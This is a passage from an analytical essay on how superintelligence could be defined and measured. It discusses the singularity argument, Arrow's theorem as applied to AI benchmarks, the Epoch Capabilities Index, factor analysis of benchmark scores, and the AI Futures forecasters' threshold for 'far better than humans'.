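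Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and would abandon the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence altogether. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and there are far too many goals and environments to list and weight without being arbitrary. Humans do badly in most of them. For example, we cannot function on the sea floor without equipment or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", combining superhuman insight with errors few people would make, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle. They think we will probably stay ahead of AI at some things as long as it is built differently from us.

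The last point is a forecast, not an objection to the concept, and it needs more support. KataGo's failure to notice a threatened ring of stones is an example of the kind of error in question. But a different design is only a reason to expect a different pattern of strengths. A machine's abilities could be very uneven and still exceed human abilities in every area, in which case it would be superintelligent.

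### Growth without a measure

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that the concept of general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level. But he denies that there are good grounds to expect self-improving machines to quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

The lack of a measure is most damaging to claims about how far machines could exceed humans and how fast their intelligence could grow. Some proponents speak of machines two or three orders of magnitude above humans. That means a hundred or a thousand times as intelligent, a comparison that requires a ratio scale. Growth rates usually require one too. Rises from 1 to 2 units and from 2 to 4 are both 100% increases, but the second adds twice as many units.

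Thorstad's example is the number of transistors in the best circuits, which rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent. He expects many readers to find this implausible. Anyone who accepts it should explain what "intelligence" means here, and why more of it should bring a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines.

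Thorstad thinks intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. But whether growth is linear depends on the scale. A chess player rated 400 points above another should score about ten points for every one the weaker player gets. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power adds 200 rating points to a program. After four increases, its rating has grown linearly by 800 points, but it should outscore its original version by about 100 to 1. Measured by that ratio, its strength has grown exponentially, though more slowly than the computing power. The survey is therefore weak evidence that intelligence grows slowly. It does support Thorstad's demand for a measure, but his own claim needs one too.

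His other arguments don't have this problem. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks also slow research, as they did for the project that had to wait for cells to grow. These are reasons to expect slower growth, but they leave open whether machines could surpass us by a wide margin after a century of small steps.

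One reply is to measure technological progress instead of intelligence. *rebooting the singularity*, a forum post about a paper written with Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, describes the singularity hypothesis as the claim that there will be a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. The paper separates a weak version from a strong one and defends the weak version as better supported and nearly as worrying. In the discussion below the post, Davidson's co-author imagines copying Ava, a talented researcher, many times. A laboratory that keeps hiring engineers has to settle for less able ones, whereas every copy is as good as Ava. A commenter replies that a company of Avas would become a "groupthink factory" because they would share all her blind spots.

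The comparison is between amounts of "quality-weighted" research effort. Although researchers are easier to count than intelligence is to measure, someone still has to judge how much the thousandth Ava adds.

### Chalmers's substitute for intelligence

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers had already stated the growth argument without the word "intelligence", using two capacities, G and H, instead. G amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more G is at least proportionally better at creating systems that have G. H is a capacity people care about, and a large enough increase in G always raises it. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If people can create a system with more G than they have, both capacities will grow enormously unless something intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

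If human programming ability (G) is 1 and people build a system with an ability of 1.1, that system is 1.1 times as good as people at building such systems, so it can build one with an ability of at least 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. After n generations the ability is at least 1.1ⁿ, which passes 100 in the 49th generation. H may grow more slowly than G. If a hundredfold rise in H needs a thousandfold rise in G, it takes 73 generations.

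Now suppose each gain is half the previous one, so 10% is followed by 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. G then never rises more than about 21% above the human level, however many generations follow. The argument depends on gains staying proportional, and Thorstad's arguments about ideas and bottlenecks are reasons to doubt that they will.

Chalmers recognises that the choice of scale also matters. He writes that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one. In the example, the logarithm of G rises by the same amount in every generation, so its percentage growth keeps falling. This difficulty is more manageable, though still present, when programming ability replaces intelligence, because testers can time how long a system takes to complete a fixed project, and time has a true zero.

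His evidence for proportional gains was weak. He suggested that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad points out that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Restating the argument purely in terms of design ability doesn't make the example convincing, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that his lead over the average person was small. The example is also a single case from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful.

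METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up progress at Anthropic is much better evidence, because it concerns AI that helps build AI. But it covers only one short period, and Thorstad accepts that gains can be proportional for a while. He doubts only that they will stay proportional through many generations.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a different worry, that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too centred on humans. Chalmers replied in 2012, in a second article also called *The Singularity*, that a human-centred measure would at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously. This reply also applies to H, which Chalmers chose because humans care about it.

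Which other capacities would rise along with programming ability remains an open question. Chalmers finds it more plausible that the ability to do science would rise with it than the ability to be happy. An excellent designer might be able to create happy systems without being happy itself. Programming ability might also grow enormously without much improvement in the ability to solve social problems, wage war or make peace. He suspects that enough capacities would rise together to make the result interesting.

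"Enough" may still be far fewer than "virtually all", so the result could be a very jagged system, which the philosopher Susan Schneider would call a savant. Chalmers's substitution therefore helps the argument for rapid growth more than it helps Bostrom's definition. It most directly predicts something closer to Carlsmith's "advanced capability", provided that the abilities that rise include those that confer power.

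## Whether scores from different domains can be combined

A jagged system is hard to place on a single scale. Suppose system A scores 90 in one domain and 35 in another, while system B scores 60 in both. A has the higher arithmetic mean, 62.5 to 60, but B has the higher geometric mean (the square root of the two scores multiplied together), 60 to about 56. A ten-point gain in one domain offsets a ten-point loss in the other under the arithmetic mean, whereas the geometric mean depends on ratios, so doubling one score only offsets halving the other. A's 35 therefore counts against it more under the geometric mean.

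People who agree to use the arithmetic mean can still disagree about whether A or B scores higher, because they may weight the domains differently. A scores higher only if the first domain gets more than 5/11 of the total weight, or about 45%. If it gets 40%, A scores 57 and B still scores 60.

### When no rule is needed

One system dominates another if it does at least as well in every domain and better in at least one. No sensible rule for combining the scores can then rank it lower, whatever the weights. In the ten-domain test by Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 because it scores higher in seven domains and the same in the other three, which are storing memories, retrieving them, and speed. The test weights all domains equally, which gives totals of 57% for GPT-5 and 27% for GPT-4. Different weights could change these totals but could not put GPT-4 ahead.

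Rival systems of the same generation can rank differently in different domains. The research group Epoch AI publishes an overall index of AI capability, with separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, and set a record in mathematics, but trailed in software engineering, by 164 to 167. Neither model leads in every domain, so which one counts as more capable depends on how the domains are weighted.

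Dominance also becomes rarer as the list of domains grows. If a system has a 90% chance of being ahead in each domain, independently of the others, its chance of being ahead in all of them is 35% for ten domains and about 0.003% for a hundred.

Good's definition avoids combining scores because it requires a machine to outperform every human in every domain. A definition that requires this only in "virtually all" domains loses that advantage, because deciding how much each exception matters amounts to choosing weights.

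### Domains as voters

One way to avoid comparing points in chess with points in chemistry is to use only rankings. Each domain ranks the candidates, as a voter would, and the majority decides. This works well with two candidates. With three it can go badly wrong, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in 1785. Consider a law that, like the Sanders–Casar bill, covers systems that exceed humans in most domains, and suppose there are three domains:

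| Domain | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old system | humans | new system |
| 2 | humans | new system | old system |
| 3 | new system | old system | humans |

The law covers the old system because it beats humans in domains 1 and 3. It doesn't cover the new system, which beats the old one in domains 2 and 3 but loses to humans in domains 1 and 2. A developer could therefore escape the ban by releasing a system that beats the banned one in most domains.

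*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports such cycles in language models' results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. In formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, Qwen1.5 was the fastest, and GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers. If each measure counts as one vote, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. Trying different sets of three measures turned up cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. These votes come from measures of performance rather than domains, but the arithmetic is the same.

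The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that replacing majority voting with a cleverer rule doesn't solve the problem. Applied to domains, his theorem concerns four conditions:

- The rule always produces a complete ranking without cycles, however the domains rank the systems.
- If every domain ranks one system above another, the combined ranking does too.
- The order of any two systems depends only on how each domain orders those two.
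- No single domain decides every comparison.

With three or more systems, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all four.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied the theorem to AI benchmarks, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. Many ranking-based benchmarks count how often each model beats another, which breaks the third condition. In their example, four tasks rank three models in the order P, Q, R; three rank them Q, R, P; and two rank them R, P, Q. They then add a fourth model, S, which ranks directly below Q in all nine tasks.

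| Model | Wins before S arrives | Wins afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 16 |
| Q | 10 | 19 |
| R | 7 | 9 |
| S | | 10 |

P and Q were tied, but Q now leads, although their order on each task is unchanged. (The paper lists 17 wins for P, an error that doesn't affect the overall order.) Gordienko and colleagues found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 MMLU subjects. In world history, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all fifteen models already ranked, dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5.

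### Comparable scores

The arithmetic mean never produces a cycle, and adding a new model can't change the order of two existing ones. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out the mean, because the mean uses how far apart two systems are in each domain as well as which is ahead. It therefore fails the third condition as Arrow stated it. *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) contrasts Arrow's setting with that of the economist Amartya Sen, who studied rules that combine numerical scores.

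The numbers must also be comparable, so that a point in one domain has a fixed worth in the other. If the examiners in the opening example mark the first test out of 50 instead of 100, A's scores become 45 and 35 and B's become 30 and 60. B now has the higher arithmetic mean, by 45 to 40. The geometric mean still ranks the two systems in the same order, because halving one domain's scores reduces both systems' results in the same proportion. But it requires scales with a true zero. If both tests give everybody 100 extra points, A's geometric mean is about 160.2 and B's is 160, so A takes the lead.

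In practice, how much ability in one domain counts relative to ability in another often depends on accidents of test design. If every system scores between 50 and 52 in law and between 10 and 90 in chess, a simple average ranks them almost entirely by chess. Zhang and Hardt add that when progress is easier on one task than another, an average gives more credit for the easier progress. Equal weights don't remove the problem, because a point can count the same in every domain without representing the same amount of ability.

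### An election with infinitely many voters

Arrow's theorem assumes a finite number of voters. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, avoids the theorem by treating Legg and Hutter's environments as the voters, since there are infinitely many of them. Each environment's vote goes to the agent that earns more reward in it. Alexander specifies which sets of environments count as winning blocs, rather than weighting environments by their simplicity. One agent is more intelligent than another if the environments in which it does better form a winning bloc.

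If the environments are divided into two sets, exactly one of the sets is a winning bloc. Any set that contains a winning bloc is also a winning bloc, and so is the overlap between two winning blocs. Mathematicians call a collection of sets that follows these rules an ultrafilter. The overlap rule prevents cycles, because if A beats B throughout one winning bloc and B beats C throughout another, then A beats C throughout their overlap, which is also a winning bloc.

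With finitely many environments, these rules imply a dictator, which is a single environment that determines the overall result. If the environments are divided into two groups, the result in one group must determine the overall result. If that group is divided, the same is true of one of its parts, and so on until only one environment is left. A single environment would be a poor test of intelligence, because an agent that ignored its surroundings and followed a memorised list of actions could match any other agent there. With infinitely many environments, the division need never end, and some ultrafilters have no dictator.

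*Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this method because theorems about the Legg–Hutter score were too hard to prove, but the method is badly flawed as a way to identify a superintelligence. Mathematicians can prove that ultrafilters without a dictator exist, but they can't write one down. Under such an ultrafilter, no finite set of environments can decide a comparison, because dividing the set repeatedly would leave a single environment that decides it, which would be a dictator. So an agent could fail every test that people ever devise and still count as the more intelligent one.

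The method also ignores margins. Beating a rival by 10,000 units of reward counts the same as beating it by 0.00001. Alexander defends this by pointing out that the same environment could have had all its rewards multiplied by 10,000. That is reasonable, but it means that "far surpass" has no meaning in this framework. The method gives no credit for breadth either. If a system behaves like one agent in some environments and like another in the rest, Alexander proves that it is exactly as intelligent as one of the two, because one of the two sets of environments determines the result. A machine that combined the strengths of two specialists would therefore rank no higher than the better specialist. Alexander accepts that the comparison is "rather monolithic".

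### Diverse tests make unstable rankings

Zhang and Hardt measured how much rankings depend on arbitrary choices in seven actual benchmarks, each of which averages a limited number of scores. They rated each benchmark's diversity from 0, if all its tasks rank the models identically, to 1, if the rankings look random. They then replaced some of the correct answers in each task's key with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their order. If the examiners did this to half the answers in A's best domain, A's lead there would fall from 30 points to 15 and B would have the higher average.

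The more diverse the benchmark, the more its ranking could change (correlation 0.96). On SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks (diversity 0.13), the worst combination of changes reversed the order of 12% of model pairs. On OpenLLM, which mixes common sense, mathematics and science (diversity 0.82), it reversed 54%. For eleven benchmarks that combine rankings, Zhang and Hardt instead added weaker models and found a lower correlation, 0.61.

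The test is harsh because it can randomise up to about 99% of a task's answers, which practically deletes the task, and it searches for the most damaging combination. But even when at least half of every task's answers had to stay unchanged, the search could reverse 13% of the pairs on OpenLLM. This is a problem for definitions of superintelligence, which by their nature need a diverse set of tasks.

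This problem disappears if the domains largely agree. Gordienko and colleagues describe several patterns of agreement that rule out cycles. In one, the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks those on either side lower the further they are from it. Three people choosing a room temperature usually have preferences like this, and a majority can then settle on the middle of their three preferred temperatures. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and the pattern held in every MMLU subject for 1,426 of them, or 41%. Combining scores can therefore still work despite Arrow's theorem, but this depends on how far the domains agree, which researchers can measure.

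### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known attempt to put AI models on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes its method. Benchmarks go out of date quickly, and few models have been tested on all the same ones. The method links benchmarks through models that have been tested on several of them, much as a teacher could compare two pupils who sat different exams if enough classmates had sat both.

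Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The method assumes that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. As C increases, the expected score rises towards 100% along an S-shaped curve, which is steeper when α is larger. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

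Adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged. So does doubling every C and D while halving every α. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are for temperature, and Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The result is at best an interval scale, and whether equal steps represent equal differences in capability depends on the assumed curve. Someone could stretch the upper part of the scale, adjust the curves to match, and fit the data just as well.

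Epoch AI's *Methodology* converts the scale into expected scores on two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles). The last row below extends the calculation with the same formula.

| ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | about 91% | over 99% |

The last row matters because Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Its score is 24 points above GPT-5's, slightly more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A score of 174 has no meaning by itself, as Epoch AI acknowledges. When the index began, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the evaluator METR's "time horizon", which measures how long people take to do the tasks a model can complete.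 If that relation still held, Fable 5.2 could handle tasks about 28 times as long as GPT-5 could.

None of this shows how the model compares with people, because the official index includes no human scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

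The single number summarises benchmark results well, accounting for 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Genewein and colleagues, whose employer, Google DeepMind, funded the method, call it a sound framework for extrapolating capabilities. But Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its weight. Developers can also train a model for particular benchmarks, which *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats as a way of manipulating the vote.

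### How much one factor explains

Other researchers let the data show how many numbers they need. Principal components analysis starts from a table of models and their scores and finds the weighted sum of benchmarks that varies most from model to model. This is the first component. The second is the weighted sum that captures most of what remains, and so on. If n benchmarks all have the same positive correlation r with each other, the first component's share of the total variance is

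r + (1 − r)/n.

For ten benchmarks with a correlation of 0.6, that is 64%.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) applied the analysis to 16 models on more than fifty benchmarks for AI agents. The first component explained 67.1% of the variance, as the formula gives for a typical correlation of about 0.66. When the researchers analysed the 5,896 individual tasks instead, the share fell to 32.0%. They conclude that averaging tasks into benchmarks hides independent abilities.

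That is only partly right, because averaging also removes luck. If every pair of tasks has a correlation of 0.3, the averages of two separate sets of 100 tasks have a correlation of 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7/100), or about 0.98. A weak common factor can therefore make the averages correlate almost perfectly, even if most of what decides each task is peculiar to it. The actual figure of 67.1% is much lower than this suggests. Some of the benchmarks have few tasks, which would lower it, but the benchmarks probably also test partly different abilities. With only 16 models, neither percentage is precise.

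Topic labels are a poor guide to how those abilities are divided. *BenchScope* (2026) found eight significant components in BigCodeBench, which contains only programming tasks of one type, but only one in another benchmark, BFCL. The programming tasks differ in the reasoning they require, and features such as the software libraries they use explain little of the pattern. Sorting domains by subject could therefore count one ability several times and group eight under one heading.

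Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by their colleague Greg Burnham, in which two components explained most of the variance in essentially the same data they used. The first matched their capability score. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combined strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models. This second component seems to reflect one company's priorities more than any natural division of intelligence.

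### What the correlations can support

If scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, most reasonable weightings rank the models in nearly the same order. The evidence therefore supports using an index to compare today's models and follow their progress. It doesn't show that the models contain a single thing called intelligence. Among pupils aged five to fifteen, shoe size and spelling are strongly correlated because both improve with age. Similarly, AI models from different years differ in training data, computing power and methods, and improvements in these tend to raise many scores at once. If a developer concentrated on one ability, such as AI research, that ability could improve much faster than the others, and the scores would no longer rise and fall together.

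The common factor in machines need not match the one in humans either. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten domains from a theory based on more than a century of research into such correlations. But GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, which would be an extraordinary combination in a person, so the correlations found in people are a poor guide to how abilities go together in machines.

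Direct comparison makes the difference plain. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) adds nine levels of human performance to the data, from average people to committees of experts. Most people find some visual puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the reverse. No single index can reproduce both patterns, and the one-number version of the analysis had to leave out eight benchmarks that humans find easy. The fuller version gives everyone four scores:

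| Axis | Leading models compared with people, summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | above every human level, including committees of experts |
| Agentic work (long practical tasks) | about level with a skilled generalist |
| Fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles) | probably above average people, below experts |
| Older question-answering tests | unknown, because nobody had run these tests on the latest models |

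The four-score version predicted missing results much better than a single index did, but only 6% of the possible scores were available. The analysis settled on these axes only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Four of its ten runs placed some human levels differently, though even in those runs the leading models were below average people on abstract puzzles. The researchers also suspect that the lead in science reflects wide recall more than the ability to do research. The exact positions are therefore doubtful, but the data clearly don't show models dominating people, and a high average can't make up for that under a definition that requires superiority in virtually all domains.

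The tests limit what any index can show about minds far above ours. A common factor among today's models may not hold for much more capable ones, just as shoe size predicts spelling ability among children but not among adults. People also wrote the tests, usually for abilities they consider worth testing and know how to mark. Ho and colleagues think their own selection of tests probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Even an enormous lead in an ability that no human had thought to test, or whose results no human could check, would not raise a machine's score.

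## How large a margin counts as "far"

A definition based on a score still needs a threshold for how large a lead counts as "far". In his 2010 article, Chalmers suggested that a machine is far more intelligent than humans if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. That gap is clearly huge, but its size is ambiguous even on a scale with a true zero, because "as far beyond" could mean the same difference or the same ratio. A mouse has about 70 million neurons and a person about 86 billion. If neurons were the measure, the same difference would require a machine with about 172 billion, twice as many as a person. The same ratio would require roughly 100 trillion, about 1,200 times as many as a person. Neuron count is a poor measure of intelligence, but a better measure would leave the same ambiguity.

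### The scale of minds

Yudkowsky and Bostrom argue that people misjudge such distances because they mostly compare themselves with one another. We tend to picture a scale from a "village idiot" to Einstein. On a scale that also includes mice, chimpanzees and possible machines, Yudkowsky and Bostrom would put those two people almost side by side. Brain anatomy supports this. Einstein's brain had the same parts as anyone else's and was about the same size, whereas a chimpanzee's is only about a third as large. In the 2014 book, Bostrom uses the wider scale to explain why a machine might seem to leap from stupid to brilliant. It could cross the whole human range in a short time without improving any faster than before.

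Similar brains are good evidence of similar mental machinery, but weaker evidence of similar performance, which most definitions of superintelligence are based on. In chess, humans cover almost the whole range of performance. A person who has never learned the rules is as hopeless as a mouse, while a world champion rated 2,800 should score about 1,000 points for every one scored by a club player rated 1,600. Humans probably cover much less of the range in tasks that mice also do well, such as finding the way home. Anyone who draws a single scale of minds therefore has to use their own judgement about where to put the mouse.

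If Yudkowsky and Bostrom are right, even several times the human range is a short distance on the scale of minds. A machine could then meet a definition that measures "far" in multiples of that range and still fall well short of the margin Chalmers required.

### Faster, more numerous or better

A superintelligence can be far ahead because it is faster, consists of more minds or thinks better, which Bostrom calls speed, collective and quality superintelligence in his 2014 book. In his example, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

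We can state the margins for speed and collective superintelligence as numbers, such as 10,000 times the speed or a million copies. For quality, Bostrom points to the gap between people and other animals. Chimpanzees would presumably never design a telescope, no matter how many there were or how long they had. He concludes that quality superintelligence would be the most capable form, because it could solve problems that the other two could not, in practice, solve directly. He also thinks any of the three could eventually create the other two, so the differences may matter less in the long run.

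*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), an early forecast from the AI Futures Project, used all three. It defined a "superhuman AI researcher" as a system that does the job of the best human researcher 30 times faster, with 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers, or 900 times the working time. The next milestone, the "superintelligent AI researcher", kept these requirements and added a lead in quality. In December 2025, AI Futures dropped both factors of 30 and limited the system to a small share of the company's computers. Its current formula for "much better" therefore depends almost entirely on quality, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

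### A real lead and a large one

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* requires a system to outperform teams of experts by two standard errors, which shows that it is ahead but not that it is far ahead. The scale also requires a minimum margin, but over AGI rather than over people. The system's combined score, which runs from 0 to 1, must be two "steps" above the score at which it counted as AGI. In one version, each step divides the distance from a perfect score by a fixed factor, which the examiners choose and publish in advance. If the system counted as AGI at 0.90 and the factor is about 2.7, as in the paper's example, two steps shrink the distance from 0.10 to about 0.014, so the system needs a score of about 0.986. A system could meet both requirements by being far beyond AGI and only slightly, though reliably, ahead of the experts.

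### The AI Futures formula

AI Futures defines a large lead by how much people differ from each other. It sets out the method for AI researchers. First, imagine drawing an unlimited number of people from whatever process produced the researchers at the leading AI project, for instance by sampling parallel Earths. Find the percentile p that the AI system would reach in this population. Then convert the percentile into a number of standard deviations, s, using the normal (bell-shaped) curve. The median person is at 0, someone at the 84th percentile is at about 1, and someone at the 99.9th percentile is at about 3.1. The system is a superintelligent AI researcher when

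s(system) − s(best human) = 2 × (s(best human) − s(median human)).

The median is zero, so the threshold is three times the best human's score. If the best researcher is at 3.1, the threshold is 3.1 + 2 × 3.1 = 9.3 standard deviations. About 7 people in 10²¹ would reach that level. To expect one, we would need roughly a billion times as many people as have ever lived.

AI Futures defines artificial superintelligence as a system that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. Its test imagines giving the system to a large technology company today, with three months to prepare. The system must then be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States at that level.

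The "median professional" here is imaginary too. It is the median of everyone who has taken the SAT, the American university entrance test, if all of them had trained for the job. AI Futures chose this group because the threshold would otherwise depend on how large and how skilled each profession happens to be. The effect of size can be very large. The table below takes the best person in a field of N people to be at the one-in-N level:

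| People in the field | Best person | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 standard deviations | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 14.3 |

Without a standard population, a machine could qualify as superintelligent in a tiny profession with a much smaller lead than it would need in a large one. Using former SAT candidates as the standard population is a sensible remedy, but nobody can observe how good those millions of people would be at patent law if they had trained for it.

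### Three times as far, or fifty times as good

The model also assigns people a level of "research taste", or skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the December 2025 version, a researcher at 3.1 standard deviations had 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. The model treats taste as growing exponentially around the human range, so each further 3.1 standard deviations multiplies it by 3.7. At 9.3 standard deviations, taste is 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 51 times the median researcher's and about 14 times the best researcher's.

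| Scale | Median researcher | Best researcher | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0 | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| Research taste | 1 | 3.7 | about 51 |
| Rarity in bits | 1 | 10 | about 67 |

The last row measures rarity in bits, as optimisation power does. The same system is three times as far from the median as the best human is, or fifty times as good as the median. In bits, it is nearly seven times as exceptional as the best human, but none of these ratios measures how intelligent the system is.

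"Twice the gap" doesn't settle how large the margin must be either. If we apply it directly to taste, the best researcher scores 3.7, which is 2.7 above the median, so the threshold is 3.7 + 5.4 = 9.1. That is only about 5.2 standard deviations above the median, a level one person in 12 million would reach. In a population of eight billion with the same spread of talent, nearly 700 people would pass the threshold for superintelligence.

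Kokotajlo and Lifland measured the gap in the logarithm of skill, but explained it in two ways that don't quite agree. In one, the machine's lead over the best researcher, in logarithms, is twice the best researcher's lead over the median. In the other, it is "2 doublings more" than the best researcher's lead. If the best researcher is ten times as good as the median, the machine must be 100 times as good as the best researcher on the first reading and 40 times as good on the second. The two readings agree only if the best researcher is four times as good as the median.

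The later switch to standard deviations makes no difference to research taste, because in the model the logarithm of taste follows a normal curve. It could matter a great deal for skills with a different distribution.

### What the 2026 updates changed

AI Futures has repeatedly revised its forecasts, but the formula for superintelligence appears unchanged. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) mainly changed the estimates of how quickly AI was learning to handle longer coding tasks. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised the figure for the best researcher's taste in response to a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. Lifland raised his estimate from 3.7 to 4 times the median, and Halstead chose 4.35. Kokotajlo's estimate was already close to 4.

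The threshold is still 9.3 standard deviations, but that means 4³ = 64 times the median taste on Lifland's new estimate and about 82 times on Halstead's. Small disagreements about the best humans become much larger when the formula extends them to a machine. The forecasters also word the definition less carefully when they speak informally. In an interview that month, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland described superintelligence as much better than the best humans at "every cognitive task", which is stricter than "virtually all".

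### Whether the formula holds up

The formula improves on "twice as intelligent" because it compares one gap with another, so it needs no true zero. It also starts from ranks, so it gives the same threshold on any scale of skill that keeps people in the same order, such as taste or the logarithm of taste. This answers part of Brock's complaint that nobody has shown intelligence to be a quantity.

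However, these distances come from the normal curve, a convention that spaces people by how rare their level of taste is. Another valid method is to measure how much taste each person has, calculate the standard deviation and divide the system's lead by it. Under the model's own assumptions about taste, this puts the best researcher about 5.4 standard deviations above the average and the threshold about 103 above it.

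Ranks also can't measure differences outside the human range. Athletics officials call a false start if a sprinter reacts within a tenth of a second of the gun, on the assumption that nobody can react that quickly. If that assumption is right, a machine that reacts in 0.09 seconds is faster than every possible human. It is at the 100th percentile even of an infinite population, so the formula puts it infinitely many standard deviations above the median, and does the same for a machine that reacts in a millionth of a second. A mouse is at the zeroth percentile for most human professions, so its distance below us is infinite too, and the formula can't express Chalmers's comparison.

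Even where an imaginary person could match the machine, nobody can measure its percentile against real people, because that would require 10²⁰ of them. The forecasters have to extrapolate from people who exist, and they have a little evidence that their curve has the right shape within the human range. In a survey with only twelve respondents, taste rose about as fast per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. We can't infer from this what happens at nine standard deviations, and the forecasters' own model has taste grow more slowly than an exponential as it approaches a limit.

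The formula therefore works as a stipulated definition inside a forecasting model, where everyone can see what "much better" stands for and change the numbers. If someone used it to test a real system, the result would depend mostly on the assumptions of whoever drew the curve.

### Measuring the lead directly

Some leads can be measured in a natural unit. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of research taste by the computing power it saves. By this measure, a researcher who matches an expert's score using half as much computing power for experiments has twice the expert's taste. Computing power has a true zero, so ratios such as "twice" are meaningful.

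TasteVal sets eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested designs experiments and draws conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent runs the experiments. The coding agent is the same for every model, so programming skill doesn't affect the result. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best expert attempt at each problem as the standard. The best of the 20 models tested, Opus 5.5, had 2.3 times the experts' taste (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' did.

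This is a clear lead, but much smaller than the 14-fold lead over the best researcher that the AI Futures formula requires. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the best of the few experts who tried each problem is probably less able than the best researcher at a leading AI company, and because TasteVal supplies the problem instead of requiring the researcher to find one.

Even with a good unit, there is a choice about what to measure. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores on the same problems have kept doubling every 14.6 months. At these rates, the multiplier would grow about 29-fold in the time it takes the final score to double. Both trends can be correct, because when extra experiments bring little improvement, a slightly better score can be worth a great deal of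 computing power. The multiplier may matter more to a company that pays for the computing, and the final score to someone waiting for a discovery.

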